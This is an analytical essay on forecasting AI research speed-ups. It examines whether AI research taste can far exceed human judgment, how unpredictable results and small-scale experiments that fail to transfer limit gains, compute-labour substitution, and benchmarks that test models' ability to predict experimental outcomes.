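Kokotajlo and Lifland reason by analogy with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. They suggest that human ability could extend about as far beyond today's best researchers as those researchers are above their more ordinary peers. Among a thousand Earths, or a million, there might be a person with about ten times the taste of today's best. They call this highly speculative, and it is higher than the later model's curve implies. That curve multiplies taste by 1.53 for each standard deviation. If each Earth had 1,000 researchers at a leading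 company, the best researcher across a thousand Earths would be one in a million and would have about twice the taste of the best on one Earth. The best across a million Earths would have 3.4 times the taste of the best on one.

Lotka's law shows that a curve can be badly wrong beyond the data. Taken literally, it implies that one author in a million writes about 600,000 papers. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives less extreme predictions, but nobody has checked it in that range either. Randomness in research results may also limit the gains from better judgment well before the curve would.

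Some large gaps between people are gaps in outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 percent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. They ask whether anyone can identify such winners in advance. An AI could reach that end of the scale through skill only if the winners are at least partly predictable.

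### Whether AI climbs the same scale

The AI Futures Model's single scale for taste suits people, whose research skills usually improve together. An AI's skills can be much more uneven. If Shockley was right that the skills multiply, an AI that is 50 percent better than the median researcher at seven of his eight skills, but only a twentieth as good at thinking of a good problem, would produce about 85 percent as much as that researcher. If the eighth skill then caught up with the others, the AI's output would rise thirtyfold. Such an AI would seem stuck for a long time and then quickly pass the whole human range, so a constant taste slope would not describe its progress in either period.

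Researchers also differ partly because some have more information. If a star researcher's advantage comes partly from knowing the results of experiments that others haven't seen, an AI with access to all of a company's records could close that part of the gap at once, without any growth in effective compute. Once it had read all the records, it could gain no more this way. The AI would therefore cross the human range faster than the model implies and then gain less above it.

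The scale also mixes two different units. The surveys compare people inside companies that hire only strong researchers, whereas Redwood Research's guess of how fast AI improves uses standard deviations within a whole profession, which are larger. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If the company's median researcher is at the 99th percentile of the field, one standard deviation of the field multiplies taste by between 1.6 and 2.7. At the model's median slope, m would then be between 0.28 and 0.58, which ranges from below β to far above it. This correction goes in the opposite direction from the correction for luck and could be larger, but it rests on two forecasters' guess about people they mostly haven't worked with.

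## How far unpredictable results limit the value of better judgment

The fastest takeoffs in these forecasts need AI to choose experiments much better than the best human does. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI at the limits of intelligence would get at least 1,000 times as much out of its choice of experiments as the best people do, before counting any advantage in carrying them out. Whether such an improvement is possible also depends on the experiments, because nobody can choose well among experiments whose results are impossible to foresee.

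### The case for a thousandfold headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sharp diminishing returns near the top of the human range, and they know of no reason to think that people are close to the limits of general intelligence. They add that the human brain is inefficient in known ways, and that AI developers can vary the size, architecture and learning algorithm of a mind far more than human biology does. They don't claim to know how far AI could surpass human ability. In the *AI 2027* scenario the progress multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, but they say the story would be basically the same if it levelled off at 1,000.

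All their reasons for expecting so much headroom concern the mind making the choices. Those reasons would hold equally well in a field where results were pure chance, even though the best possible mind would choose no better than a beginner there.

### Results that nobody can foresee

AI experiments can be unpredictable for several reasons. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different scores, so chance can decide whether a small improvement seems to work. Other results depend on facts that nobody has recorded. Others follow entirely from the code and the data, but the shortest way to work them out is to run the code.

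In *You can't skip exploration*, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that even the best reasoner in the world, with everyone's general knowledge combined, would have to experiment to discover anything new. He allows a partial exception for a perfect simulation of the subject, because a researcher could experiment inside it. That exception probably doesn't help AI research much, because a training run is already a computation, and a simulation exact enough to replace it might take as much compute as the run.

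In the theory of the value of information, an experiment has value only if its result could change what a company does next. Suppose a company can adopt only one of two changes to its training method. Change A will certainly improve efficiency by 2 percent. Change B has a one in ten chance of improving it by 20 percent and otherwise does nothing, so it also averages 2 percent. If the company tests B first and falls back on A when B fails, it gains 3.8 percent on average (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2).

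An AI that already knew whether B worked would also gain 3.8 percent on average, and would save only the resources needed for the test. Foresight is therefore worth more when tests take more resources, but it can never be worth more than the experiments it replaces.

### A model of choosing among ideas

A simple model, which no published forecast uses, illustrates how much the limit on foresight matters. Suppose the natural logarithm of an idea's quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An idea one standard deviation above the typical one is then worth 2.7 times as much if σ is 1, and 7.4 times as much if σ is 2. A judge scores N ideas, and the company tries the one with the highest score. The scores have a correlation of ρ with true log quality, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect foresight.

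Let z be the top score the judge can expect among N ideas, in standard deviations above the average score. It is about 2.5 for 100 ideas and 3.85 for 10,000. The chosen idea's log quality is on average only ρσz above the middle of the pool, because some of its high score is the judge's error. Converting from logarithms to actual values gives an expected gain over random choice of about

exp(ρσz − ρ²σ²/2)

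The subtracted term is there because a random choice also hits an outstanding idea now and then.

| Pool of ideas | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, 100 ideas (narrow pool) | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| σ = 1, 10,000 ideas | 3.0 | 8.4 | 16 | 28 |
| σ = 2, 10,000 ideas (wide pool) | 8 | 49 | 130 | 300 |

The formula treats the top score as fixed at its average, so it underestimates the largest gains. With perfect foresight, the exact figure is about a tenth higher than the formula's for the narrow pool and about a quarter higher for the wide pool.

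A judge with a ρ of 0.3 picks the better of two random ideas about 60 percent of the time, rising to 70 percent for a ρ of 0.6 and 80 percent for 0.8. Baig, Joren and Benton found that experienced AI safety researchers picked the better of two research proposals 77 percent of the time and the best AI model 60 percent, but "better" there meant the proposal that experts preferred, not the one that worked.

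If chance accounts for 36 percent of the variance in log quality, no judge can exceed a ρ of 0.8, because ρ² is the share of the variance that the judge can predict. That limits the gain to 5.4 in the narrow pool, however intelligent the judge is, but still allows a gain of 130 in the wide pool. The spread of the ideas therefore matters at least as much as the noise.

The survey behind the AI Futures Model values the best researcher's choices at 3.70 times the median researcher's, which gives a hint about how much ideas differ in value. In the wide pool, that ratio fits a best researcher with a ρ of 0.6, who picks the better of two ideas 70 percent of the time, and a median researcher with a ρ of 0.37, who does so 62 percent of the time. That gap seems believable. In the narrow pool, the median researcher would have to choose no better than chance to give the same ratio. So either ideas differ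 a great deal in value, or the best researchers owe much of their advantage to something other than choosing ideas.

Thinking of more ideas is a poor substitute for judging them better. With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.6, going from 100 candidates to a million raises the gain only from 3.7 to about 15. Sourbut makes the same point without numbers in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's announcement of its model. A fast-thinking AI can generate many experiment designs and keep the one it likes best, but he suspects that the benefit falls off quite sharply. The one direct test so far, in *rTaste* (2026), is consistent with his suspicion. The agents' reading and search did not measurably improve their forecasts of their own experiments.

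Lifland had earlier built a simulation around a pool of this kind. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, it contains 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own running time and gain in efficiency. A team with taste T draws T of them at random and runs the one with the most gain per unit of working time. Every experiment delivers exactly the gain the team expected, so ρ is always 1. Even so, a tenfold increase in T, from 100 to 1,000, only about doubles the value of the chosen experiment when σ is 1.

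### What a thousandfold would take

If a company tries one idea in a hundred, those ideas can't average more than a hundred times the pool's average, because they can't contain more than all the value in the pool. This is true for any distribution of ideas. To beat random choice a thousandfold, the company has to reject at least 999 of every 1,000 ideas. Thinking of that many should be easy for the 200,000 AI researchers that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a leading company to be able to run in 2027, but ranking them is difficult. With 10,000 ideas and perfect foresight, a thousandfold gain requires a σ of about 2.5, which means an idea one standard deviation above the typical one is worth 12 times as much.

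The headroom claim is stronger, because it compares the AI with the best human, who already chooses much better than chance. The table gives the room that remains:

| Pool of ideas | Perfect foresight against a best human with ρ = 0.3 | Perfect foresight against a best human with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, 100 ideas | 3.7 times | 2 times |
| σ = 1, 10,000 ideas | 9 times | 3.4 times |
| σ = 2, 10,000 ideas | 36 times | 6 times |

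To reach 1,000 with σ at 2, the AI would need to choose perfectly among about two billion ideas if the best human's ρ is 0.3, and among roughly a trillion trillion if it is 0.6. A larger σ would lower these numbers, but almost all the value would then be in a few extremely rare ideas, which are also likely to be the hardest to recognise in advance.

However, Kokotajlo and Lifland count thinking of ideas and interpreting results as part of experiment selection, so their claim doesn't rest only on choosing well. Suppose that perfect foresight is worth 6 times the best human's judgment, as in the wide pool. The remaining factor of about 165 could come from having better ideas to choose from. The AI's typical idea would then need to be as good as a human idea in the top half percent. That is demanding, but much easier to imagine than a perfect ranking of a trillion trillion ideas.

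### What choosing from a list leaves out

The selection model covers only a company's choice of one idea from a finished list. A researcher's judgment also affects which ideas are on the list, how ideas are tested and what happens afterwards, and noise limits the value of judgment much less in those areas.

Sourbut likens proposing ideas to being a good chef and judging them to being a good food critic. If all of an AI's ideas are three times as valuable as a person's, the AI gets three times as much from its experiments, even when it chooses among them blindly. Kokotajlo and Lifland go further and expect AI eventually to make discoveries that people never could, which would make the progress multiplier infinite in those areas. The unpredictability of experiments doesn't rule that out, but such ideas would have to exist, and nobody can check that beforehand.

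A better experimental design gets more information from the same compute. Suppose a team wants to measure the separate effects of seven changes to a training method. It could run the old method once and each change once, for eight runs in total, but each estimate would then rest on only two runs. If it instead switches the changes on and off in a balanced pattern across eight runs, every estimate uses all eight. The balanced design is as precise as 32 runs of the simple one, provided the changes don't interact. An AI can design experiments this way without predicting their results, if it is good at statistics and takes the time to write more complicated code.

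Stopping failed runs early also helps a company that can't predict which ideas will work. Suppose nine ideas in ten fail, and a failure becomes obvious after a tenth of the planned run. A company that stops the failures at that point uses an average of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of a full run per idea, so it can try about five times as many ideas with the same compute. The gain can't exceed tenfold, however early the failures are stopped, because the one success in ten still needs its full run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman AI researchers would gain a factor of 1.5 to 3 from better debugging and early stopping together. They count monitoring runs as implementation, so this gain comes on top of their thousandfold headroom.

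Finally, results help researchers choose the next idea. A researcher who works out why one idea failed can often lower her estimate of several others. If a round of experiments raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 in the narrow pool, the next pick is worth 5.4 times a random one instead of 3.7. Sourbut treats learning more from each observation and choosing more informative observations as separate sources of progress. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste, tests both by having the AI model propose experiments and interpret the results while a separate coding agent runs the experiments.

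### The limit in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, growth in taste slows as AI approaches what the AI Futures Project calls the limits of intelligence. The Project reports that these limits usually slow the takeoff to superintelligence only a little. It leaves them out when determining whether a taste-only singularity occurs.

That treatment is reasonable if the limit is far above the human range. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in this model has about 14 times the taste of the best human. The wide pool has room for that if the best human's ρ is 0.3, because even if chance caps every judge at 0.8, a judge at the cap would have about 16 times the best human's taste. In the other cases, taste reaches its ceiling sooner. At the model's median taste exponent of 0.248, AI taste doubles each time effective compute grows about 16-fold. If the best human's ρ is 0.6, taste would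 therefore stop improving after effective compute grew 16-fold beyond the best human's level in the narrow pool, and about 1,400-fold in the wide pool. These figures count only gains from choosing, so better ideas and better tests would raise them.

Once taste stops improving, only more compute and coding labour can offset the growing difficulty of research. With both held fixed, and the difficulty exponent β at its median of 0.315, each doubling of software efficiency takes 24 percent longer than the one before, compared with 5 percent while taste is still improving. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes 32 months instead of 12.

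### Taste as a stock that wears out

Sourbut has a different objection, which applies even if the ceiling is high. He defines research taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative, and argues that people and AIs can acquire it only from experiments, their own or others'. In his comment to the AI Futures Project, he objects to treating it as a general competence that rises with capability. In his view, some parts of it, such as open-mindedness and the habit of planning for surprises, carry over between fields, but the rest is specific to one field and accumulates like capital.

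Research taste also loses value as research moves on, until researchers fall back on trial and error. Sourbut expects this to happen quickly in AI because the field moves so fast. An AI could get a head start by reading laboratory notes and interviews with experts, but this would be a one-time gain. He doesn't know how fast taste loses value, and he thinks someone should measure it.

He also gives reasons AI might accumulate taste faster than people do. Copies of an AI can share their observations directly, and together they could see far more experiments than any person sees in a lifetime. They can also spend much more time thinking about each result. He is unsure where the ceiling is.

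By the AI Futures Model's equation, his account threatens forecasts of a taste-only singularity more than forecasts that use the median values. At the median values, each doubling of software needs about 5 percent more experimentation than the last, so AI keeps getting at least as much fresh experience per doubling. In a taste-only singularity, each doubling uses fewer experiments than the last. At the pace of AI 2027, with m at about 0.65, the tenth doubling would use only about an eighth as many experiments as the first. If taste wears out by a fixed share with each doubling, AI would by then have to learn about eight times as much from each experiment to keep its judgment from getting worse.

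## Whether small experiments show which ideas work at frontier scale

AI companies try most ideas on small models and assume the results will hold at frontier scale, the size of the largest training runs. If the results do hold, a company can screen thousands of ideas with a small share of its chips, and abundant AI labour is valuable because it can write and interpret all those tests. Otherwise, every serious test needs a large run, and most of the AI workers will be waiting for chips.

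Research taste is more valuable when small experiments don't reliably show which ideas work at frontier scale. When they do, a company with ordinary judgment can test everything and keep what works. Otherwise, it helps to know which small results will hold up. That is hard to learn because it can only be learned from large runs, and a company can afford few of them.

### From tiny runs to the main training run

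Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which ideas go through larger and larger tests until a few enter the main training run.

Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas. Testing all of them at a ten-thousandth of the main run's compute takes a tenth of a main run. Testing the best 50 at a hundredth takes half a main run, and testing the best five at a tenth takes another half. The three rounds together use the compute of 1.1 main runs. If only tests at a tenth of full scale were informative, the same compute would cover 11 ideas.

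The simple selection model used earlier for the limits of foresight also applies to screening tests, with the test in place of the judge. When a company uses a test to choose among 10,000 ideas of moderately varied quality, its pick is worth 16 times as much as a random idea if the test's results correlate 0.8 with quality at full scale, and three times as much if the correlation is 0.3.

When a company uses small experiments to choose which ideas to test at larger scale, the later tests expose ideas that looked good but don't work. The company doesn't run those tests on the ideas it dropped, so it never finds out which of them would have worked at full scale.

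### How a ranking can reverse

Developers track training by the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as compute grows. For many methods, the part of the loss above an unavoidable floor follows a power law:

excess loss = a × C^(−b)

C is compute, a sets how good the method is at small scale, and b sets how quickly it improves as compute grows. Suppose method A has a = 2.0 and b = 0.08, while method B has a = 2.3 and b = 0.10.

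| Compute (smallest test = 1) | Excess loss, method A | Excess loss, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| 1,100 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

In the smallest test, method A matches method B with about a sixth of the compute. In the largest run, A needs 5.5 times as much compute as B. A company that ran only the smallest test would therefore reject B, which could have saved it more than 80 percent of its training compute.

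Testing at several sizes reduces the risk. B's disadvantage shrinks from 15 percent to 10 and then 5 over the first three rows, so a careful researcher could predict that B would eventually overtake the other method. Three runs per method take 111 units of compute instead of one, which is still negligible beside a run of a million units. But the prediction extends four orders of magnitude past the data, and random variation between runs could hide a difference in slope this small.

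With these exponents, B's efficiency relative to A grows as C^0.25. B's advantage is therefore 10 times smaller at a ten-thousandth of frontier compute than at the frontier, and 2.2 times smaller at a twenty-fifth. If the two methods had the same exponent, the advantage would be the same at every scale, and the smallest test would be enough to measure it.

### Model designs that fail to carry over

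An idea can fail to carry over to another codebase even when the model stays the same size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in one codebase. They trained models of about 223 million parameters with identical settings and compared the results on language tasks and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed them. These failures matter most for an AI that takes its ideas from published papers, since a company usually tests its own ideas within one codebase.

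Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search produced, had a loss of 2.45 at the smallest size, against 2.47 for the ordinary Transformer, and 1.55 against 1.49 at the largest. Its early lead is small enough to be chance, but its later deficit is three times as large. The Performer, a design meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts, barely improved as it grew. The ordinary Transformer scaled best of the ten, although it wasn't the best at every size.

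The most careful recent test is *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, by Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent. They compared 19 newer modifications with an unmodified model of 1.2 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks, and trained the unmodified model three times to see how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the six improvements remained statistically significant.

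Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again at 3 billion parameters. One of the two significant improvements, HybridNorm, broke down during training in all three attempts. The other seven promising modifications they tried still beat the unmodified model, and two that had clearly failed at the smaller scale failed again. But the order of the seven changed almost completely. The best at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion, and the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27.

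That correlation is far from statistically significant because it rests on seven methods, most of them run only once. The four modifications ranked third to sixth at the smaller size lie within 0.08 percentage points of one another, while repeated runs of the same model vary by about 0.2 points. Separating two methods 0.08 points apart would take more than 50 runs of each. Small tests in this study could rule out harmful changes, but they could not show which helpful change was best.

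A measurement that takes little compute can also mislead. A modification called Sigmoid Attention raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered the benchmark score by 16 percentage points, so a company that screened ideas by loss alone would have thought it nearly harmless.

Some of the failures may also be false negatives. HyperConnections and AttnRes both did worse than the unmodified model at 1.2 billion parameters, although their inventors report gains in much larger models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they rejected may help at sizes they did not test. They also kept the training settings fixed, which could hurt methods that need different ones. However, when Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one design that had done poorly, 23 still underperformed.

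### Training settings and data mixtures

For some choices, small tests predict large runs well. *Tensor Programs V* examines hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Under the usual setup, however, the best learning rate for a simple network changes roughly tenfold as its layers become 32 times as wide, so a value that works in a small model can ruin a large one.

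The cause resembles what happens when many random numbers are added. The sum of n of them typically grows with √n, so a multiplier that keeps the sum in range for a small n is wrong for a large one. Dividing the sum by √n first makes the same multiplier work for every n. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) applies this idea to a network's starting values and to each layer's learning rate, so that every layer changes by a similar amount at any width. The paper reports that a model of 6.7 billion parameters, using settings tuned on a model of 40 million, outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. Tuning the small model took 7 percent as much compute as training the large one.

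The method works for settings related to optimisation, but not for those that prevent overfitting, such as dropout. It also assumes that the company has already chosen a design. Even so, it shows that researchers can make small tests more reliable, because the learning rate transferred badly from small models to large ones until mathematical work fixed the problem.

Rankings of training data mixtures also seem to transfer to larger models. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fits a statistical model to 512 mixtures, each tested on a model of a million parameters, and predicts how mixtures will rank in larger models. Even the simplest version of the statistical model recovers most of the ranking up to a billion parameters, though the evidence at that size covers only 64 mixtures and is less certain.

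### Gains that grow with compute

The most valuable ideas may be the ones that small tests underrate most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A research process that tests ideas one at a time would likewise overstate their combined value.

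Researchers trained a modern Transformer and an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower loss, which takes more compute. At 2017 compute levels, it was an estimated 77 or so times as efficient. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one without the main improvements made since 2017 gained from extra compute at nearly the same rate, so a small test of those improvements gives roughly the right answer.

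The Transformer performed best at every size in these experiments, so the ranking never reversed. A small test would have identified the right design but greatly underestimated its advantage. A company relying on that estimate could easily make the wrong choice between a safe eightfold gain and a risky alternative.

Small experiments misled the field about how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested but diverge above them. Later researchers traced part of the error to the small size of the original models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels.

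By extrapolating their curves to 2023, they account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, 88 percent of which, on a logarithmic scale, comes from these two scale-dependent changes. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and an error in the LSTM's slope would greatly change the total. They also warn that better settings might narrow the gap, since researchers have studied LSTM scaling much less than Transformer scaling.

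They conclude that a shortage of compute can prevent researchers from discovering good ideas as well as from using them. They also say that some algorithms, like method B, could do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, though they did not find one.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if a company has enough training compute to use them. Automated research could then quickly produce much better algorithms, but the company would need more chips to get most of the benefit. That would stop a takeoff on fixed hardware, however good the AI's research taste was.

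### What happened to the automated researchers' methods

Anthropic has tried to apply methods that AI agents discovered on small models to one of its own models. The methods were for weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents two small open models, the stronger of which had 4 billion parameters. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

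The team then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by half a point, within the noise. The same method had closed 78 percent of the gap on the small models. It uses the strong model's own predictions of which of two answers is better to correct the weak teacher's labels. On the production data, those predictions were too weak to correct much.

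Anthropic tested only one method at production scale, and it failed to carry over, so nobody knows how many others would also have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the model's opinion too crudely, by having it choose A or B without any reasoning. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical account lists others that scored higher on the small models. The highest-scoring method has had no published trial at production scale.

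Wen and colleagues also report a likely case of the hidden error. Ideas that used reinforcement learning, or examples placed in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models, but the team thinks they might work on more capable ones. Anthropic suggests that cheap AI researchers could make up for weak taste by trying a very large number of ideas. That works only if their tests predict results on the model the company cares about.

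In a later, more successful experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones it had used to develop them, though that is a small increase compared with a funnel that spans a factor of 10,000. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the early version's gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Its best method used just over 2,000 training examples. Adjusting a finished model this way takes so little compute that researchers can test ideas on the model itself, so they don't need results to transfer from smaller models.

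### Whether labour can replace compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) addresses this question using data on how much compute and research labor AI companies buy. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. A fixed supply of compute eventually caps research if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1. The data contain 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

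Their answer depends on how they measure compute. If they count all research compute, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, so the two are good substitutes. If they instead count the near-frontier experiments that the compute could run, the elasticity is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

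The two results differ because the largest models kept growing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like they were substituting computing for labor. But a near-frontier experiment came to need so much more computing that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

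Whitfill and Wu account for small tests with a factor x. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier compute accurately predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000, and the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x, however large, changes neither their estimates nor their conditions for an intelligence explosion, because the number of experiments stays fixed while the number of AI workers grows. To avoid that limit, x has to keep rising. If the elasticity is near zero and AI labour doubles ten times on fixed hardware, research speeds up in proportion only if tests become about 1,000 times smaller relative to the main run and still predict just as well.

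Forethought relies on better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu respond that the same algorithms make the main model more powerful by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. Who is right depends on whether experiments of a given strength stay informative as the main model improves or have to become more powerful along with it.

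Their data can't settle this. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts nearly the same series on both sides of their equation. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, because it falls to 0.89, below the threshold, when compute prices are calculated another way.

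The AI Futures Model makes an intermediate assumption about how easily labour replaces compute. Its median setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so compute caps the gains from coding labour, but at a fairly high level. Tadepalli leaves out this question and models only how AI labour replaces human labour.

Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves (a negative difficulty exponent β), which they consider implausible. But they treat all labour as equally good. If better taste gets more out of each experiment, as the AI Futures Model assumes, an explosion requires only that the taste exponent m exceed β. A compute bottleneck therefore rules out an explosion driven by the number of AI workers, but not one driven by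 their judgment.

### Moving to research that needs less compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that companies would change what they work on. Once coding takes almost no effort, saving compute directly speeds up research, so every team would look for ways to run smaller experiments. They concede that some kinds of research lose most of their value when experiments shrink. A company could put more effort into other kinds, such as theory, evaluations, the study of models' inner workings, and scaffolds, which are programs that help a model use tools and divide up long tasks. Researchers polled for *AI 2027* also expected that losing 90% of their compute would slow them by much less than 90%.

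They expect smaller experiments to give a gain of at most 2 times with superhuman coders, and a further 1.5 to 3 times with superhuman AI researchers. The combined gain is at most a factor of six, while Newman's breakdown in Second Thoughts of the speed-up at superintelligence requires experiments to use 25 times less compute.

The evidence on transfer suggests that labour can replace a lot of compute in choosing settings and data, adjusting finished models, and refining a design whose variants all scale alike. It can replace much less in searching for new designs, because their benefits may not show until the model is large. *Tensor Programs V* is an example of what extra labour could achieve, since it relied mainly on mathematics and made later small tests more informative. Thousands of AI researchers might find similar results for model designs, which would raise x, but nobody has shown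 that such results exist.

A company could estimate how many good ideas its small tests miss by rerunning a random sample of the rejected ideas near frontier scale and counting how many beat the current method. Rerunning 20 ideas at a tenth of full scale would use as much compute as two main training runs.

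## Measuring a model's taste by having it predict and choose

The AI Futures Project had to use other abilities to infer how fast AI research taste improves, because nobody had measured taste itself. If taste is partly the ability to predict which experiments will succeed, a tester can measure it directly by describing two completed experiments to a model, hiding the results and asking which one did better. Several groups have now tried this test or a similar one. Their results range from chance level to well above human experts, partly because the groups disagree about what counts as a right answer.

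### What a score means

Most of these tests offer two options, so guessing scores 50 percent on average, with less variation when there are more pairs. Nineteen times in twenty, a guesser would score between about 40 and 60 percent on 92 pairs, and between 47.5 and 52.5 percent on 1,585 pairs.

Language models also tend to favour an option because of its position. To remove this effect, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked every question twice with the options swapped, and gave credit only when the model picked the better idea both times. Under this rule, a model that always picks the first option scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25 percent. A model that scores 52 percent can therefore have some skill. If it answered consistently on 80 percent of the pairs, it was right on 65 percent of those.

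The answer key can be wrong too, because someone copied a result incorrectly or because a second run of the same experiment would reverse it. If the key is wrong for a share e of the pairs, a judge who is truly right with probability a scores

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If e is 10 percent, a judge with perfect foresight scores 90 percent, and a judge who is right 70 percent of the time scores 66 percent. Comparing a model's score with that of human experts who take the same test is therefore more informative than comparing it with 100 percent.

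Leakage means the model has some access to the answer. It may have read the paper during training, in which case a high score reflects memory rather than taste. Testers guard against this by using ideas that appeared after the model's training data ends, or ideas that nobody has published. The wording can also give away the answer, if authors describe their own method at length and the methods it beat in a single sentence.

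### Predicting which idea wins

Jiaxin Wen and his colleagues took their pairs of research ideas from papers at leading AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, so the two methods ran under comparable conditions. The winner is the idea that did better on most of at least three benchmarks. Every test pair includes at least one idea from after June 1, 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends. Students checked the 1,585 test pairs in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11 to 2.5 percent.

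Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77 percent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 percent, so the gain also depended on having a capable model. GPT-4.1 scored only 48 percent when trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because a model that starts near chance produces poor reasoning to learn from.

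Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five judging each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent. The fine-tuned system, with a tool for looking up earlier papers, was right on 29, or 64.4 percent. Seven pairs is a small margin, though the double questioning made the scoring stricter for the system than for the people. Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a shared professional judgment.

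The 77 percent probably overstates the system's foresight. A paper's new method usually beats its baselines, since a method that lost would leave less to publish, so a model that recognised the new method could score well without predicting anything. Wen and colleagues tested for this and found about the same accuracy whether the newer or the older idea won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to choose them. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81 percent where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent where it didn't, so surface features may account for some of the score, but not most of it.

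A cleaner check used 33 pairs built from ideas that had never been made public, half of them AI-generated. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

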